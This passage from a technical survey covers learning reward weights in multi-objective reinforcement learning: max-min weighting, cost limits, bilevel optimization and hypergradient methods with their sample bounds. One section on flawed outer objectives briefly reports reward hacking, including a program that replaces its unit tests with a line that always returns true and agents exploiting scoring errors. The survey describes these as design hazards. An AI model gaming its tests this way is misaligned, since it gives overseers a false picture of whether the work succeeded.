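Maximizing $V$ selects $w_1 = 1$ and policy A, which gets zero return on the second goal. An outer loop that follows the gradient of $V$ uphill from $w_1 = 0.1$ does no better, because it stops at $w_1 = 0$ with policy B. Minimizing $V$ selects C, the policy whose lowest return across the goals is highest, and any $w_1$ strictly between 0.25 and 0.6 produces this policy.

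Minimizing works in general because, if the agent may randomize, the two orders of optimization give the same value:

$$\min_w V(w) = \max_\pi \min_i J_i(\pi).$$

The designer's judgement now enters through the choice of units for each reward. Suppose someone doubles the second reward, so that policies A, B and C earn $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1.6)$ and $(0.6, 1.2)$. The max-min solution changes from running C alone to running A three-eighths of the time and C the rest, for 0.75 on each goal, although the task is the same.

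### Max-min weights under cost limits

Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, add budgets to this scheme. In the notation used here, they solve

$$\max_\pi\; \min_i J_i(\pi) + \beta H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_j(\pi) \le b_j,$$

where $H$ is the entropy bonus. Swapping the order of optimization turns this into

$$\min_{w,\ \lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\; J_w(\pi) - \sum_j \lambda_j \big(C_j(\pi) - b_j\big) + \beta H(\pi).$$

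The weights and multipliers now minimize the same function that the policy maximizes, so updating them doesn't require the derivative of the trained policy. Each round trains a policy for the current $w$ and $\lambda$, then measures its returns and costs. The algorithm lowers each weight in proportion to its goal's return, adjusts each multiplier by the excess cost, and shifts the weights equally so that they add up to one. For example, if the weights start at $(0.5, 0.5)$, the step size is 0.1 and the returns are $(1, 0)$, the weights drop to $(0.4, 0.5)$ and then shift to $(0.45, 0.55)$, which gives the neglected goal more weight than before.

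The entropy bonus breaks ties here too. In an example from *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, three actions give rewards of $(3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(1, 1)$. The correct weights are equal, so the first two actions tie. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy chooses each of them 49.8% of the time and averages almost 1.5 per step on each goal.

Park and colleagues prove that the error in the weights and multipliers shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a level set by the error in the inner training's value estimates. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that some policy stays strictly within the limits. It also requires a state where the actions' effects on all the returns and costs vary independently, which takes at least one more action than the total number of returns and costs. Their traffic experiment has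 four actions, sixteen returns and one cost, so it can't meet this condition. For such cases, they prove a weaker result about the average of the weights over all rounds.

On small random problems with known solutions, the method's value was off by 0.004, compared with 0.325 for max-min training without the limits and 0.657 for constrained training on the average return. The larger experiments cover three tasks:

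- heating and cooling a building, with comfort on three groups of floors as the goals and a limit on power
- a simulated four-legged "ant" that should move fast in two directions, one of them slowed by friction, with a limit on control effort
- traffic lights at a crossing with 16 lanes, with waiting time in each lane as the goals and a limit on CO₂ emissions

The table gives the cost, then the lowest return. The last column shows an unconstrained method from *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025).

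| Task (budget) | Constrained max-min | Constrained average | Max-min without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building (180) | 178.7 / 639.8 | 171.4 / 620.9 | 276.9 / 664.3 |
| Ant (50) | 28.3 / 92.2 | 47.8 / 83.0 | 620.7 / 101.3 |
| Ant (40) | 36.5 / 92.9 | 36.8 / 78.8 | 620.7 / 101.3 |
| Traffic (70,000) | 69,147 / −25,229 | 67,887 / −27,830 | 88,748 / −19,700 |

The constrained max-min method stayed within every budget and achieved a higher lowest return than constrained averaging, by 3% in the building, 11% and 18% for the ant, and 9% in traffic. These figures are means over five runs, reported without a measure of spread, so the gap in the building could be noise. Freezing the weights at equal values in the building reduced the lowest return from 639.8 to 626.7, also a small effect.

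The ant results suggest that training did not reach the optimum. The policy used only 28.3 of its budget of 50, so the limit was slack. The exact solution would therefore have a multiplier of zero and match the best policy without limits, but the method of Byeon and colleagues found a policy with a higher lowest return. Tightening the budget to 40 slightly raised both the cost and the lowest return, which can't happen at an exact optimum.

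The method is also sensitive to the entropy bonus. In the building, $\beta = 0.05$ gave the result in the table, while $\beta = 0.01$ gave a cost of 269.8 and a lowest return of 563.6.

The new method trains faster than the 2024 max-min algorithm, taking 18 seconds per episode in the building instead of 49. The max-min algorithm estimates the slope of $V$ by training copies of its value network under slightly different weights, while the new method gets the slope directly from the measured returns.

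### Several outer objectives at once

Max-min weighting fits goals that matter equally and share a scale. A designer who cares about falls and speed error, but can't say how many falls a given speed error is worth, may prefer to keep them as separate outer objectives. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bilevel Learning*, study this problem for machine learning in general. For reward weights, with outer losses $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_S$ that should be low, it reads

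$$\min_w\; \big[\phi_1(w, \pi^*(w)),\ \dots,\ \phi_S(w, \pi^*(w))\big].$$

Usually no single $w$ minimizes every loss, so the algorithm looks for a change in $w$ that lowers all of them. It computes each loss's gradient with respect to $w$, including the effect on the inner solution, and combines the gradients. For example, if two outer losses have gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, their shortest weighted average is $0.2(2, 0) + 0.8(0, 1) = (0.4, 0.8)$. Subtracting a small multiple $\eta$ of this vector from $w$ lowers each loss by about $0.8\eta$. When the shortest average has length zero, no direction lowers every loss to first order. Such a point is Pareto-stationary, which is necessary but not sufficient for Pareto optimality.

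The designer chooses among these points by supplying a preference vector $r$, and the algorithm also reduces the largest product $r_s \phi_s$. Unlike a weighted sum, this criterion can reach concave parts of the front. Zhang and colleagues tested it on image classification with five tasks. The inner level fits each task's parameters to training data, and the outer level adjusts shared parameters to lower five validation losses. A task with a preference of 0.8 reached higher accuracy than the other four, which had 0.05 each, and a preference of 0.96 widened the gap.

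The algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ outer steps to bring the squared length of the combined gradient below $\epsilon$, when it can compute gradients without sampling noise. But the proof assumes that the inner loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and so has a single minimum. The loss for training a neural network policy doesn't satisfy this, and none of the experiments involve reinforcement learning.

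The preference vector is itself a set of weights, but I think it is still an improvement because the designer weighs a few outcomes that people understand instead of a dozen reward terms whose effects depend on training. A good vector is hard to name in advance, so Zhang and colleagues recommend trying many vectors and letting the designer pick from the results.

### Where to put the cost limit

A cost limit can constrain the inner training, count in the outer objective, or do both. These choices can lead to different policies even with the same budget. For example, policies A, B and C from before could have costs of 3, 1 and 3, with a budget of 2 for the average cost, and the agent could pick one of them at random before each run.

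If the limit is in the inner problem, at least half of the runs must use B. The best feasible behaviour is then B alone for first weights below 0.25, an even mixture of B and C up to 0.6, and an even mixture of A and B above that. Their returns are $(0, 0.8)$, $(0.3, 0.7)$ and $(0.5, 0.4)$. An outer objective equal to the lowest return favours the last of these, at 0.4. (The best feasible mixture of all three reaches 0.46, but it is optimal only at a first weight of exactly 0.6, where it ties with others.)

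If the limit is only in the outer objective, inner training doesn't account for it and returns A, B or C, apart from ties. Only B is within budget, so the outer loop must select B, whose lowest return is 0. Adding the cost to the weighted sum with its own learned weight doesn't help, because one of the three pure policies is still best for any fixed weights. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues demonstrated this limitation with the monitoring agent.

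| Place of the limit | Policies the method can return | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Inner problem | the best feasible policy for some weights, including mixtures | B, B with C, or A with B |
| Outer objective | policies that are best for some weights without the limit and also meet it | B |
| Both | the same as for the inner problem, minus any that fail the outer check | B, B with C, or A with B |

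Designers often implement an outer limit as a penalty, which may not enforce it. If $F$ is the lowest return minus 0.5 for each unit of excess cost, C scores 0.1 and B scores 0, so the outer loop ranks C above B even though C exceeds the budget. An outer limit also doesn't stop the agent from running infeasible policies during the search, which matters if the search uses a physical robot.

It is therefore better to constrain a cost in the inner problem if the agent can measure it during training, and to use the outer objective for limits that can only be checked afterwards, such as a limit on falls on real hardware when training is in simulation. If both levels include the same limit, the outer check is redundant when the inner problem is solved exactly, but it can catch a policy that still slightly exceeds the limit after training.

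Park and colleagues point out that setting a budget is hard outside simple problems, and that trying out thresholds can be unsafe. It may not be clear which quantities to limit and which to reward. An outer loop over the reward weights doesn't solve either problem.

### When the best weights differ from the designer's

If the designer can already express how much each goal matters as fixed weights $w^0$, the natural outer objective is $F = J_{w^0}$, the return under those weights. Learning the weights is then pointless if inner training is exact, because $\pi^*(w^0)$ has the highest $J_{w^0}$ of any feasible policy.

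Real learners are not exact. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, introduced the idea of an optimal reward function, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the one that maximizes the designer's score of an agent's whole lifetime when that agent learns from it:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big], \qquad h = \text{the agent's history when it learns from } r.$$

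The designer's own reward is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward can't do worse. It can do better if it makes up for a weakness in the learner.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this with rewards that are weighted sums, as in multi-objective reinforcement learning. The agent is a simulated bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors, and the designer cares only about how many it eats. The agent's reward has one weight on eating and another on taking actions it hasn't tried recently in the same place. They limited how many steps ahead the agent could plan. At intermediate depths, the best weights helped, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. With eight steps, the agent could plan a route to any worm, and the advantage disappeared.

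In three other experiments the limitation was in what the agent could see or model. The table gives worms eaten per step.

| Limitation | Designer's own reward | Best weights found | Reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| can't see the worm from a distance | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| can't tell two dark locations apart | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| doesn't model how the wind depends on the worm's position | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

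In the first of these, the agent trained on the designer's reward did worse than one that acted at random, which ate 0.0060 worms per step. The best weights were 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions not tried recently. These weights make the agent search the corridors, though nobody would choose them to express what matters. In the dark room and the wind, the best weights penalized visits to places that the agent predicted badly, so it took a longer route to avoid them.

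Those two sets of weights also worked when Sorg and colleagues swapped them between the tasks, as did a rounded version of both. The experiments are small, though, and most of the worlds were built to expose a particular weakness. The fifth experiment used a standard task, swinging up a two-link arm, and learned weights helped at every resolution of the value function except the coarsest.

Policies like BRUCE's come from limited training and networks of limited size, so the argument applies to them in principle. It also implies that good weights depend on the learner, so they may no longer be the best after a change of algorithm, network or training time.

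### When the outer objective is flawed

Learning reward weights by bilevel optimization assumes that the outer objective $F$ measures what the designer wants. If it doesn't, the outer loop can make the problem worse by searching for the weights that best exploit the error. Suppose $F$ counts falls but not whether the robot reaches its goal. The outer loop can then improve its score by moving weight from speed to smoothness until the robot stands still. Energy limits won't prevent this, since standing still uses little energy. An engineer tuning the weights by hand would notice at once that the robot had stopped moving.

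*Reward Function Design* gives two examples of high scores earned in undesired ways, one by a boat in a racing game and the other by a program that replaces its unit tests with a line that always returns "true". Helpful extra rewards can also become goals in themselves. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell mention agents that fixate on noisy television screens because the noise is always new. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent had to open boxes to get food, and the best of 54,000 reward functions gave it some reward for opening them. Other reward functions led the agent to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but it then ate less.

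The outer level has less freedom than direct training on $F$ because it can only choose among policies that do well on some weighting of the designer's rewards. A dozen weights can't produce a trick that all of those rewards discourage, but they may be enough to exploit noise in $F$. Suppose 100 weight vectors all produce gaits that fall in 5% of walks, and the outer loop tests each gait on 100 walks. There is a 98% chance that at least one gait will fall in at most one test walk, and the outer loop will select it as an improvement. Testing the selected policy again on new walks removes this bias but doesn't fix an $F$ that measures the wrong thing.

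A designer can also restrict what the weights can change. *Redeeming intrinsic rewards via constrained optimization* notes that adding a weighted exploration bonus to the task reward biases the result, so the best policy for the sum may not be the best for the task. Potential-based shaping avoids this bias by adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step, where $\Phi$ is a fixed function of the state and $s'$ is the next state. Over a long run these terms cancel except for the one at the start, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of feasible policies stays the same. If the outer loop learns weights only for such terms, it can help a limited learner without changing which policy is best for the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that the classical guarantee covers only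 fixed terms, so it doesn't automatically extend to weights that change during training.

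## Differentiating a trained policy with respect to the weights

Once a designer has chosen $F$, the outer procedure can improve the weights by gradient ascent. This requires the hypergradient, which is the derivative of $F$ with respect to the weights, taken through the fully trained policy. Its difficult part is $d\pi^*/dw$, which describes how the trained policy changes with the weights. Retraining with each weight changed slightly would give an estimate, but calculus can give the derivative from a single trained policy.

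### The hypergradient

Suppose there are no cost limits and training maximizes the weighted return plus an entropy bonus:

$$G(w,\theta) = J_w(\pi_\theta) + \beta H(\pi_\theta).$$

If training ends at a maximum $\theta^*(w)$, the gradient there is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta G\big(w, \theta^*(w)\big) = 0.$$

(A cost limit can stop the policy at a point where this gradient isn't zero, which changes the derivation.) The equation holds for every $w$, so the derivative of its left side with respect to $w$ is also zero. A change in $w$ affects the left side directly and through $\theta^*$, which gives

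$$\nabla^2_{\theta w} G + \nabla^2_{\theta\theta} G\; \frac{d\theta^*}{dw} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{dw} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} G\big)^{-1}\, \nabla^2_{\theta w} G.$$

The Hessian $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} G$ describes the curvature of the objective around the trained policy. Changing the weights changes the gradient there, and the parameters move until the curvature cancels that change. They have to move further in nearly flat directions, which is why the formula contains the inverse of the Hessian.

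For a weighted sum, the other matrix is simple. The weight $w_i$ multiplies $J_i$, so column $i$ of $\nabla^2_{\theta w} G$ is $\nabla_\theta J_i$, the ordinary policy gradient for goal $i$. If $F$ depends on the weights only through the policy, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = \nabla_\theta F^\top M^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta J_i, \qquad M = -\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} G.$$

A weight should therefore rise if the parameter changes that help its goal also help $F$, with flat directions counting more than steep ones.

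### An example with two actions

An agent chooses once between two actions. Action A earns 1 on the first goal and nothing on the second, and action B does the reverse. The first goal has weight $w$, the second has weight $1-w$, and the entropy bonus has coefficient $\beta = 0.5$. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, the inner objective is

$$G = wp + (1-w)(1-p) + 0.5\,\big[-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)\big].$$

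Setting its derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives the response map:

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4w-2)}}.$$

At $w = 0.5$, the agent chooses each action half the time. The second derivative of $G$ with respect to $p$ is then $-0.5/(p(1-p)) = -2$, and the mixed derivative is 2, so the general formula gives $dp/dw = 1$.

Suppose the designer wants the agent to choose A 55% of the time and sets $F = -(p-0.55)^2$. At $p = 0.5$, the derivative of $F$ with respect to $p$ is 0.1, so the hypergradient is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. A gradient step with learning rate 0.5 moves the weight to 0.55, where $p$ is 0.5498. The exact optimum is $w = 0.5502$.

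The entropy bonus makes the policy in this example change smoothly with the weight. The slope at $w = 0.5$ is $1/(2\beta)$, so a smaller bonus makes the response steeper near that weight and flatter farther away. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a starting weight of 0.7, the agent chooses A 99.97% of the time. That is far from what the designer wants, yet the hypergradient is only −0.012, because small changes in the weight hardly affect the policy. Without the bonus, the hypergradient is zero at every weight except 0.5, where the policy jumps and the derivative doesn't exist.

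### The cost of the Hessian

A network with $n$ parameters has a Hessian with $n^2$ entries. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, calculate the Hessian's size for a policy that controls a simulated walker. The policy network has about 2.6 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 7 trillion entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take 27 terabytes, but the graphics card used in the experiments had 11 gigabytes of memory.

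The outer procedure can avoid storing the matrix, because it only needs the vector $v = M^{-1}\nabla_\theta F$. Each $\partial F/\partial w_i$ is the dot product of $v$ with $\nabla_\theta J_i$, so the same $v$ works for every weight. Conjugate-gradient methods find $v$ by multiplying the Hessian by a series of vectors, and automatic differentiation can compute these products without forming the Hessian. However, each product requires a pass through the whole policy network, and each outer step requires several products.

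In reinforcement learning, changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, so an algorithm without a model of the environment has to estimate the second derivatives from trajectories. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, consider this too resource-intensive to be practical. PARL, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues for aligning policies with human preferences, uses the inverse Hessian, but its convergence proof assumes the necessary derivatives are available.

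One cheaper option is to differentiate through only the last few training steps. Two others keep the fully trained policy and avoid its Hessian.

### Comparing two trained policies

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, brought penalty methods to bilevel reinforcement learning. They drop the requirement that the policy be optimal for its weights, and instead charge it for being suboptimal:

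$$\max_{w,\,\theta}\; F(w,\theta) - \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[\max_{\theta'} G(w,\theta') - G(w,\theta)\Big].$$

The bracket is the amount by which the policy falls short of the best policy for $w$. A small $\sigma$ penalizes this shortfall heavily, so the solution stays close to that of the two-level problem. Shen and colleagues prove that if $F$ lies between $-C/2$ and $C/2$, then $\sigma \le \delta/C$ keeps the shortfall at the exact solution to at most $\delta$. For example, if $F$ is a success rate, subtracting 0.5 puts it between −0.5 and 0.5, so $C = 1$ and $\sigma \le 0.01$ keeps the shortfall to at most 0.01.

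This version needs only first derivatives. For fixed weights, let $\pi_\sigma$ be the policy that maximizes $G + \sigma F$, and let $\pi^*$ be the one that maximizes $G$ alone. Each policy is optimal for its own objective, so Danskin's theorem applies, as it did for Lagrange multipliers, and the indirect effects of $w$ drop out. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, give the gradient for a general reward function. For reward weights it reduces to

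$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} \approx \frac{J_i(\pi_\sigma) - J_i(\pi^*)}{\sigma}.$$

The outer procedure trains one policy on the weighted rewards and another on the same rewards plus a small bonus for $F$. If the policy with the bonus earns more on goal $i$, then putting more weight on that goal should also raise $F$, so $w_i$ should increase.

In the two-action example at $w = 0.5$, the true hypergradient is 0.1. Since the two weights add up to one, the estimate is the change in $J_1 - J_2$ divided by $\sigma$. The last column gives the number of sampled actions needed from each policy to get a standard error of 0.01.

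| $\sigma$ | $p$ with the bonus for $F$ | Estimated hypergradient | Actions per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5250 | 0.050 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.5045 | 0.091 | 2 million |
| 0.01 | 0.5005 | 0.099 | 200 million |

A smaller $\sigma$ reduces the bias, but it also brings the two policies closer together, and dividing by $\sigma$ magnifies the noise in the measured difference. This trade-off determines the sample bound of Gaur and colleagues. To reduce the squared length of the hypergradient to $\epsilon$, their method needs $\sigma^2$ of about $\epsilon$. Keeping the noise equally low takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples per outer step. With about $\epsilon^{-1}$ outer steps, the total is about $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

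*Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, November 2026) avoids the trade-off by evaluating both policies on the same trajectories, reweighted by how likely each policy is to produce them. Since the policies are nearly identical, these weights are too, and the noise in the difference shrinks along with $\sigma$. The noise therefore stays bounded after dividing by $\sigma$, and the total sample complexity falls to $\epsilon^{-2}$. The method must also control the errors of the learned value estimates in the same way, because two estimates can each be accurate while their difference, divided by a tiny $\sigma$, is useless.

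Training two policies to completion for each outer step is also wasteful. Zeng and colleagues instead update both policies, their value estimates and the reward parameters together, taking the smallest steps on the reward parameters. They therefore don't need to decide in advance how accurately to solve each inner problem.

They also let the entropy bonus fade during training, so that the weights end up suited to the original problem rather than the regularized one. If several policies are optimal, the learned policy approaches the most random of them as the bonus vanishes. In their proof, however, the bonus shrinks very slowly, in proportion to $k^{-1/20}$ after $k$ iterations, so halving it takes about a million times as many iterations. In a 10-by-10 grid world, where the outer level placed a goal and the inner policy learned to reach it, the method converged to a substantially better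 solution than comparable methods. A variant with a fixed bonus generally ended at worse solutions of the original problem.

### Using the formula for the best policy

With an entropy bonus, the best unrestricted policy has a known form, the Boltzmann policy:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the weighted return, including future entropy bonuses, that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In 2025, Yang, Gao and Yuan used this formula to compute a hypergradient without a Hessian in problems with finitely many states and actions. Saxena and colleagues extended the approach to continuous problems and neural network policies in July 2026.

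For reward weights, differentiating the logarithm of the formula gives

$$\frac{\partial \ln \pi^*(a\mid s)}{\partial w_i} = \frac{Q_i(s,a) - V_i(s)}{\beta}.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected return on goal $i$ alone after action $a$, and $V_i(s)$ is its average over the policy's actions. The difference $Q_i(s,a) - V_i(s)$ is called the action's advantage. Raising goal $i$'s weight therefore makes an action more likely if it is better than average for that goal. In the two-action example at $w = 0.5$, action A has an advantage of 0.5 on the first goal and −0.5 on the second. Shifting weight from the second goal to the first raises $\ln p$ at a rate of $(0.5 + 0.5)/0.5 = 2$. Since $p$ is 0.5, it rises at a rate of 1, which matches the slope from the Hessian formula.

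If $F$ is the average of a score $f$ that each episode receives, the hypergradient is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[f \sum_t \big(Q_i(s_t,a_t) - V_i(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a network to estimate returns, and here that network would need one output per goal. Saxena and colleagues tackle a harder case, in which the outer level learns a reward network with about 130,000 parameters per copy. The value estimates then have to predict the discounted sum of the reward's gradient, which has one component per parameter, whereas a dozen reward weights would need only a dozen components.

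This method has no $\sigma$ to shrink, so about $\epsilon^{-1}$ samples for each of $\epsilon^{-1}$ outer steps are enough, or $\epsilon^{-2}$ in total. However, the formula is exact only if the policy network can represent the Boltzmann policy. If it can't, the hypergradient has an error that more data won't remove. For example, the humanoid's bell-curve policy can't match a Boltzmann policy that favours two very different actions in the same state.

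Saxena and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated walker and a simulated cheetah. A script compared 500 pairs of short motion clips according to the true reward, and the algorithm learned its reward from these comparisons. Over five random seeds, it earned more true reward than the 2025 penalty method on both tasks. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the hypergradient, because they didn't compare the algorithm with a version that lacks the term for the policy's response. They also set $\beta$ to 100 in the new algorithm, which divides that term by 100.

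### Sample bounds and what they assume

The table combines comparisons from Saxena and colleagues and from the November paper by Gaur and colleagues with the assumptions stated in the individual papers. Each bound is the number of samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, needed to find reward parameters at which the squared length of the hypergradient is about $\epsilon$. None of these inner problems has a cost limit. Under the PL (Polyak–Łojasiewicz) condition, the gradient can be small only where the objective is close to its best value.

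| Method | States and actions | Main assumptions about the inner problem | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL, 2024 | continuous | a single best policy, with known second derivatives | no bound |
| Shen and colleagues, 2024 | finite | regularization and smoothness | no bound |
| Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025 | finite | entropy bonus | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ |
| Gaur and colleagues, 2025 | continuous | PL for the inner objective combined with $F$ | $\epsilon^{-3}$ |
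| Zeng and colleagues, January 2026 | finite | PL that weakens with the bonus, invertible Hessian | $\epsilon^{-3}$ with a fixed bonus, $\epsilon^{-10}$ with a fading one |
| Saxena and colleagues, July 2026 | continuous | PL, invertible Hessian at the trained policy | $\epsilon^{-2}$, plus the error from the policy class |
| Gaur and colleagues, November 2026 | continuous states, finite actions | strong pull towards a reference policy, exact value estimates possible | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |

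Published comparisons differ on some older work. For a 2024 method by Thoma and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues list a bound of $\epsilon^{-4}$, while Saxena and colleagues list none.

Reducing $\epsilon$ by a factor of ten multiplies the number of samples by 100 under a bound of $\epsilon^{-2}$, by 1,000 under $\epsilon^{-3}$ and by 10 billion under $\epsilon^{-10}$. Improving on $\epsilon^{-2}$ may be difficult. Gaur and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Ji that methods using noisy first derivatives need at least that many samples in a related class of bilevel problems, although the result doesn't cover reinforcement learning directly.

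The weights can be bad even when the hypergradient is small. The bounds guarantee only an approximately stationary point, which could be a local maximum, a saddle point or a plateau. In the two-action example with $\beta = 0.05$, the squared hypergradient at $w = 0.7$ is about 0.00015. An algorithm with a target of $\epsilon = 0.001$ could stop there, even though the agent almost always chooses A and the designer wanted it to choose A 55% of the time. How strict a given $\epsilon$ is also depends on the units of $F$ and the weights, which can differ between tasks.

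The assumptions are a bigger obstacle for neural policies. Saxena and Aggarwal observe that most analyses of bilevel optimization still assume smoothness, convexity or another strong condition on the inner problem. The PL condition is weaker than strong convexity, but Zeng and colleagues point out that even this condition fails for common policy parameterizations.

The November paper by Gaur and colleagues gives simple counterexamples. In one, an agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, and takes the better action with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\sin\theta$. At $\theta = -\pi/2$ the gradient is zero, but the agent takes the better action only a quarter of the time, when it could do so three quarters of the time. This point is a minimum, so a small disturbance would let the agent escape. But a slightly different policy family has a local optimum that isn't the best policy,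 and penalizing distance from a reference policy doesn't remove it, no matter how strong the penalty is.

The same paper shows that a network with two or more hidden layers has a zero gradient when all its hidden weights are zero. If the policy with those weights isn't optimal, the PL condition fails on any set of parameters that includes them, so a proof that requires PL over the whole parameter space doesn't apply. This doesn't show that training will get stuck, because networks normally start from random weights.

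An algorithm that doesn't use the Hessian can still depend on it in its proof. Saxena and colleagues drop the PL condition on the objective that includes $F$, but they keep it for the inner objective and assume that the Hessian at the trained policy is invertible. Ordinary networks often violate the invertibility assumption. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the policy unchanged. The objective is flat in that direction, so the Hessian has no inverse. The agent's behaviour may still respond smoothly to the reward weights, but the proof doesn't establish that.

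Zeng and colleagues require the Hessian to be invertible at every parameter setting. This can't hold as stated, even for the softmax table in their analysis, because adding the same number to every action's score in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. The objective is therefore flat in that direction, and the Hessian is not invertible.

Gaur and colleagues go furthest towards replacing such assumptions with proofs about a specific network. They penalize distance from a reference policy strongly enough that the objective curves downward in every direction near the starting parameters, and they show that training stays in that region with high probability. However, the guarantee concerns only the best policy near the reference, which may not be the best overall. It also requires a fixed set of features that can exactly represent the value of every policy in the region. In a small problem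 built to meet all the conditions, the squared hypergradient fell at about the predicted rate. The theorem does not cover BRUCE, which has continuous actions.

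## How cost limits change the derivative

The Hessian formula for the hypergradient assumes that training ends where the gradient of the inner objective is zero. With a cost limit, training can instead end at that limit, where the gradient still points towards higher cost. Changing the weights then moves the policy only in directions that keep it within the limit. Sometimes there are no such directions, and the hypergradient is zero even though better weights exist.

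### The two-action example with a budget

In the two-action example, the agent chooses action A with probability $p$, the first goal has weight $w$, and the entropy bonus has coefficient 0.5. The designer wants the agent to choose A 55% of the time, so $F = -(p-0.55)^2$. Now suppose the agent may choose A at most 60% of the time.

The budget makes no difference until $w \approx 0.601$, where the earlier curve reaches 0.6. For all larger weights, the policy stays there:

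$$p(w) = \min\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4w-2)}},\ 0.6\right).$$

Once the budget is active, the Lagrange multiplier equals the derivative of the inner objective with respect to $p$ at $p = 0.6$, which is $2w - 1 - 0.5\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 2w - 1.203$.

| Weight $w$ | $p$ | Multiplier | $F$ | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.0025 | 0.100 |
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
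| 0.60 | 0.599 | 0 | −0.0024 | −0.094 |
| 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.197 | −0.0025 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.597 | −0.0025 | 0 |

The hypergradient is zero at $w = 0.9$, so gradient ascent that starts there never moves, even though $w = 0.55$ is better. A small difference in the starting weight can decide the outcome. With a learning rate of 0.5, a search that starts at 0.60 reaches 0.553 in one step, while one that starts at 0.61 stays there.

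Without the budget, the agent would choose A 83% of the time at $w = 0.9$. The hypergradient would be −0.315, and one step would lower the weight to 0.742. The budget therefore brings the policy closer to what the designer wants but removes the information the outer procedure needs to improve further.

A zero hypergradient can also be correct. If the designer wanted A 70% of the time, 60% would be the best feasible share, and every weight above 0.601 would be optimal and produce the same behaviour. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $p$ distinguishes this case from a target of 55%. With the 70% target, $F$ improves only if $p$ rises above the budget, whereas with the 55% target it improves if $p$ falls, which the budget allows.

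Replacing the hard limit with a penalty makes the derivative nonzero again, but small. Suppose the penalty is $50(p-0.6)^2$ whenever $p$ exceeds 0.6. At $w = 0.9$, the agent chooses A 60.6% of the time, and the hypergradient is −0.002. With the same learning rate, the search takes almost 300 steps to bring the weight down to 0.6. A weaker penalty would speed this up, but the agent would exceed the limit by more.

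### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

For larger problems, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions take the place of the zero-gradient equation. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives them as first-order necessary conditions for an optimum of a smooth constrained problem. Let $L$ be the Lagrangian as before, but with the entropy bonus included, so that it subtracts the penalties from $G$ instead of $J_w$. At a trained policy $\theta^*$ with multipliers $\lambda$, the conditions are

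$$\nabla_\theta L = 0, \qquad C_j \le b_j, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_j\,(C_j - b_j) = 0.$$

The equation on the left replaces $\nabla_\theta G = 0$. The return may still have a nonzero gradient, as long as the multipliers times the cost gradients cancel it. At $w = 0.9$ in the example, the slope of $G$ and the multiplier are both 0.597. The equation on the right, called complementary slackness, means that the multiplier is zero when a cost is below its limit.

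Limits with room to spare therefore don't affect the solution locally, and *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2025) differentiates the conditions for the active constraints only. For reward weights the result is fairly simple, because neither the costs nor the budgets depend on $w$. Let $M = -\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} L$, and let $D$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the active costs. Differentiating $\nabla_\theta L = 0$ and $C_j = b_j$ with respect to $w$ gives

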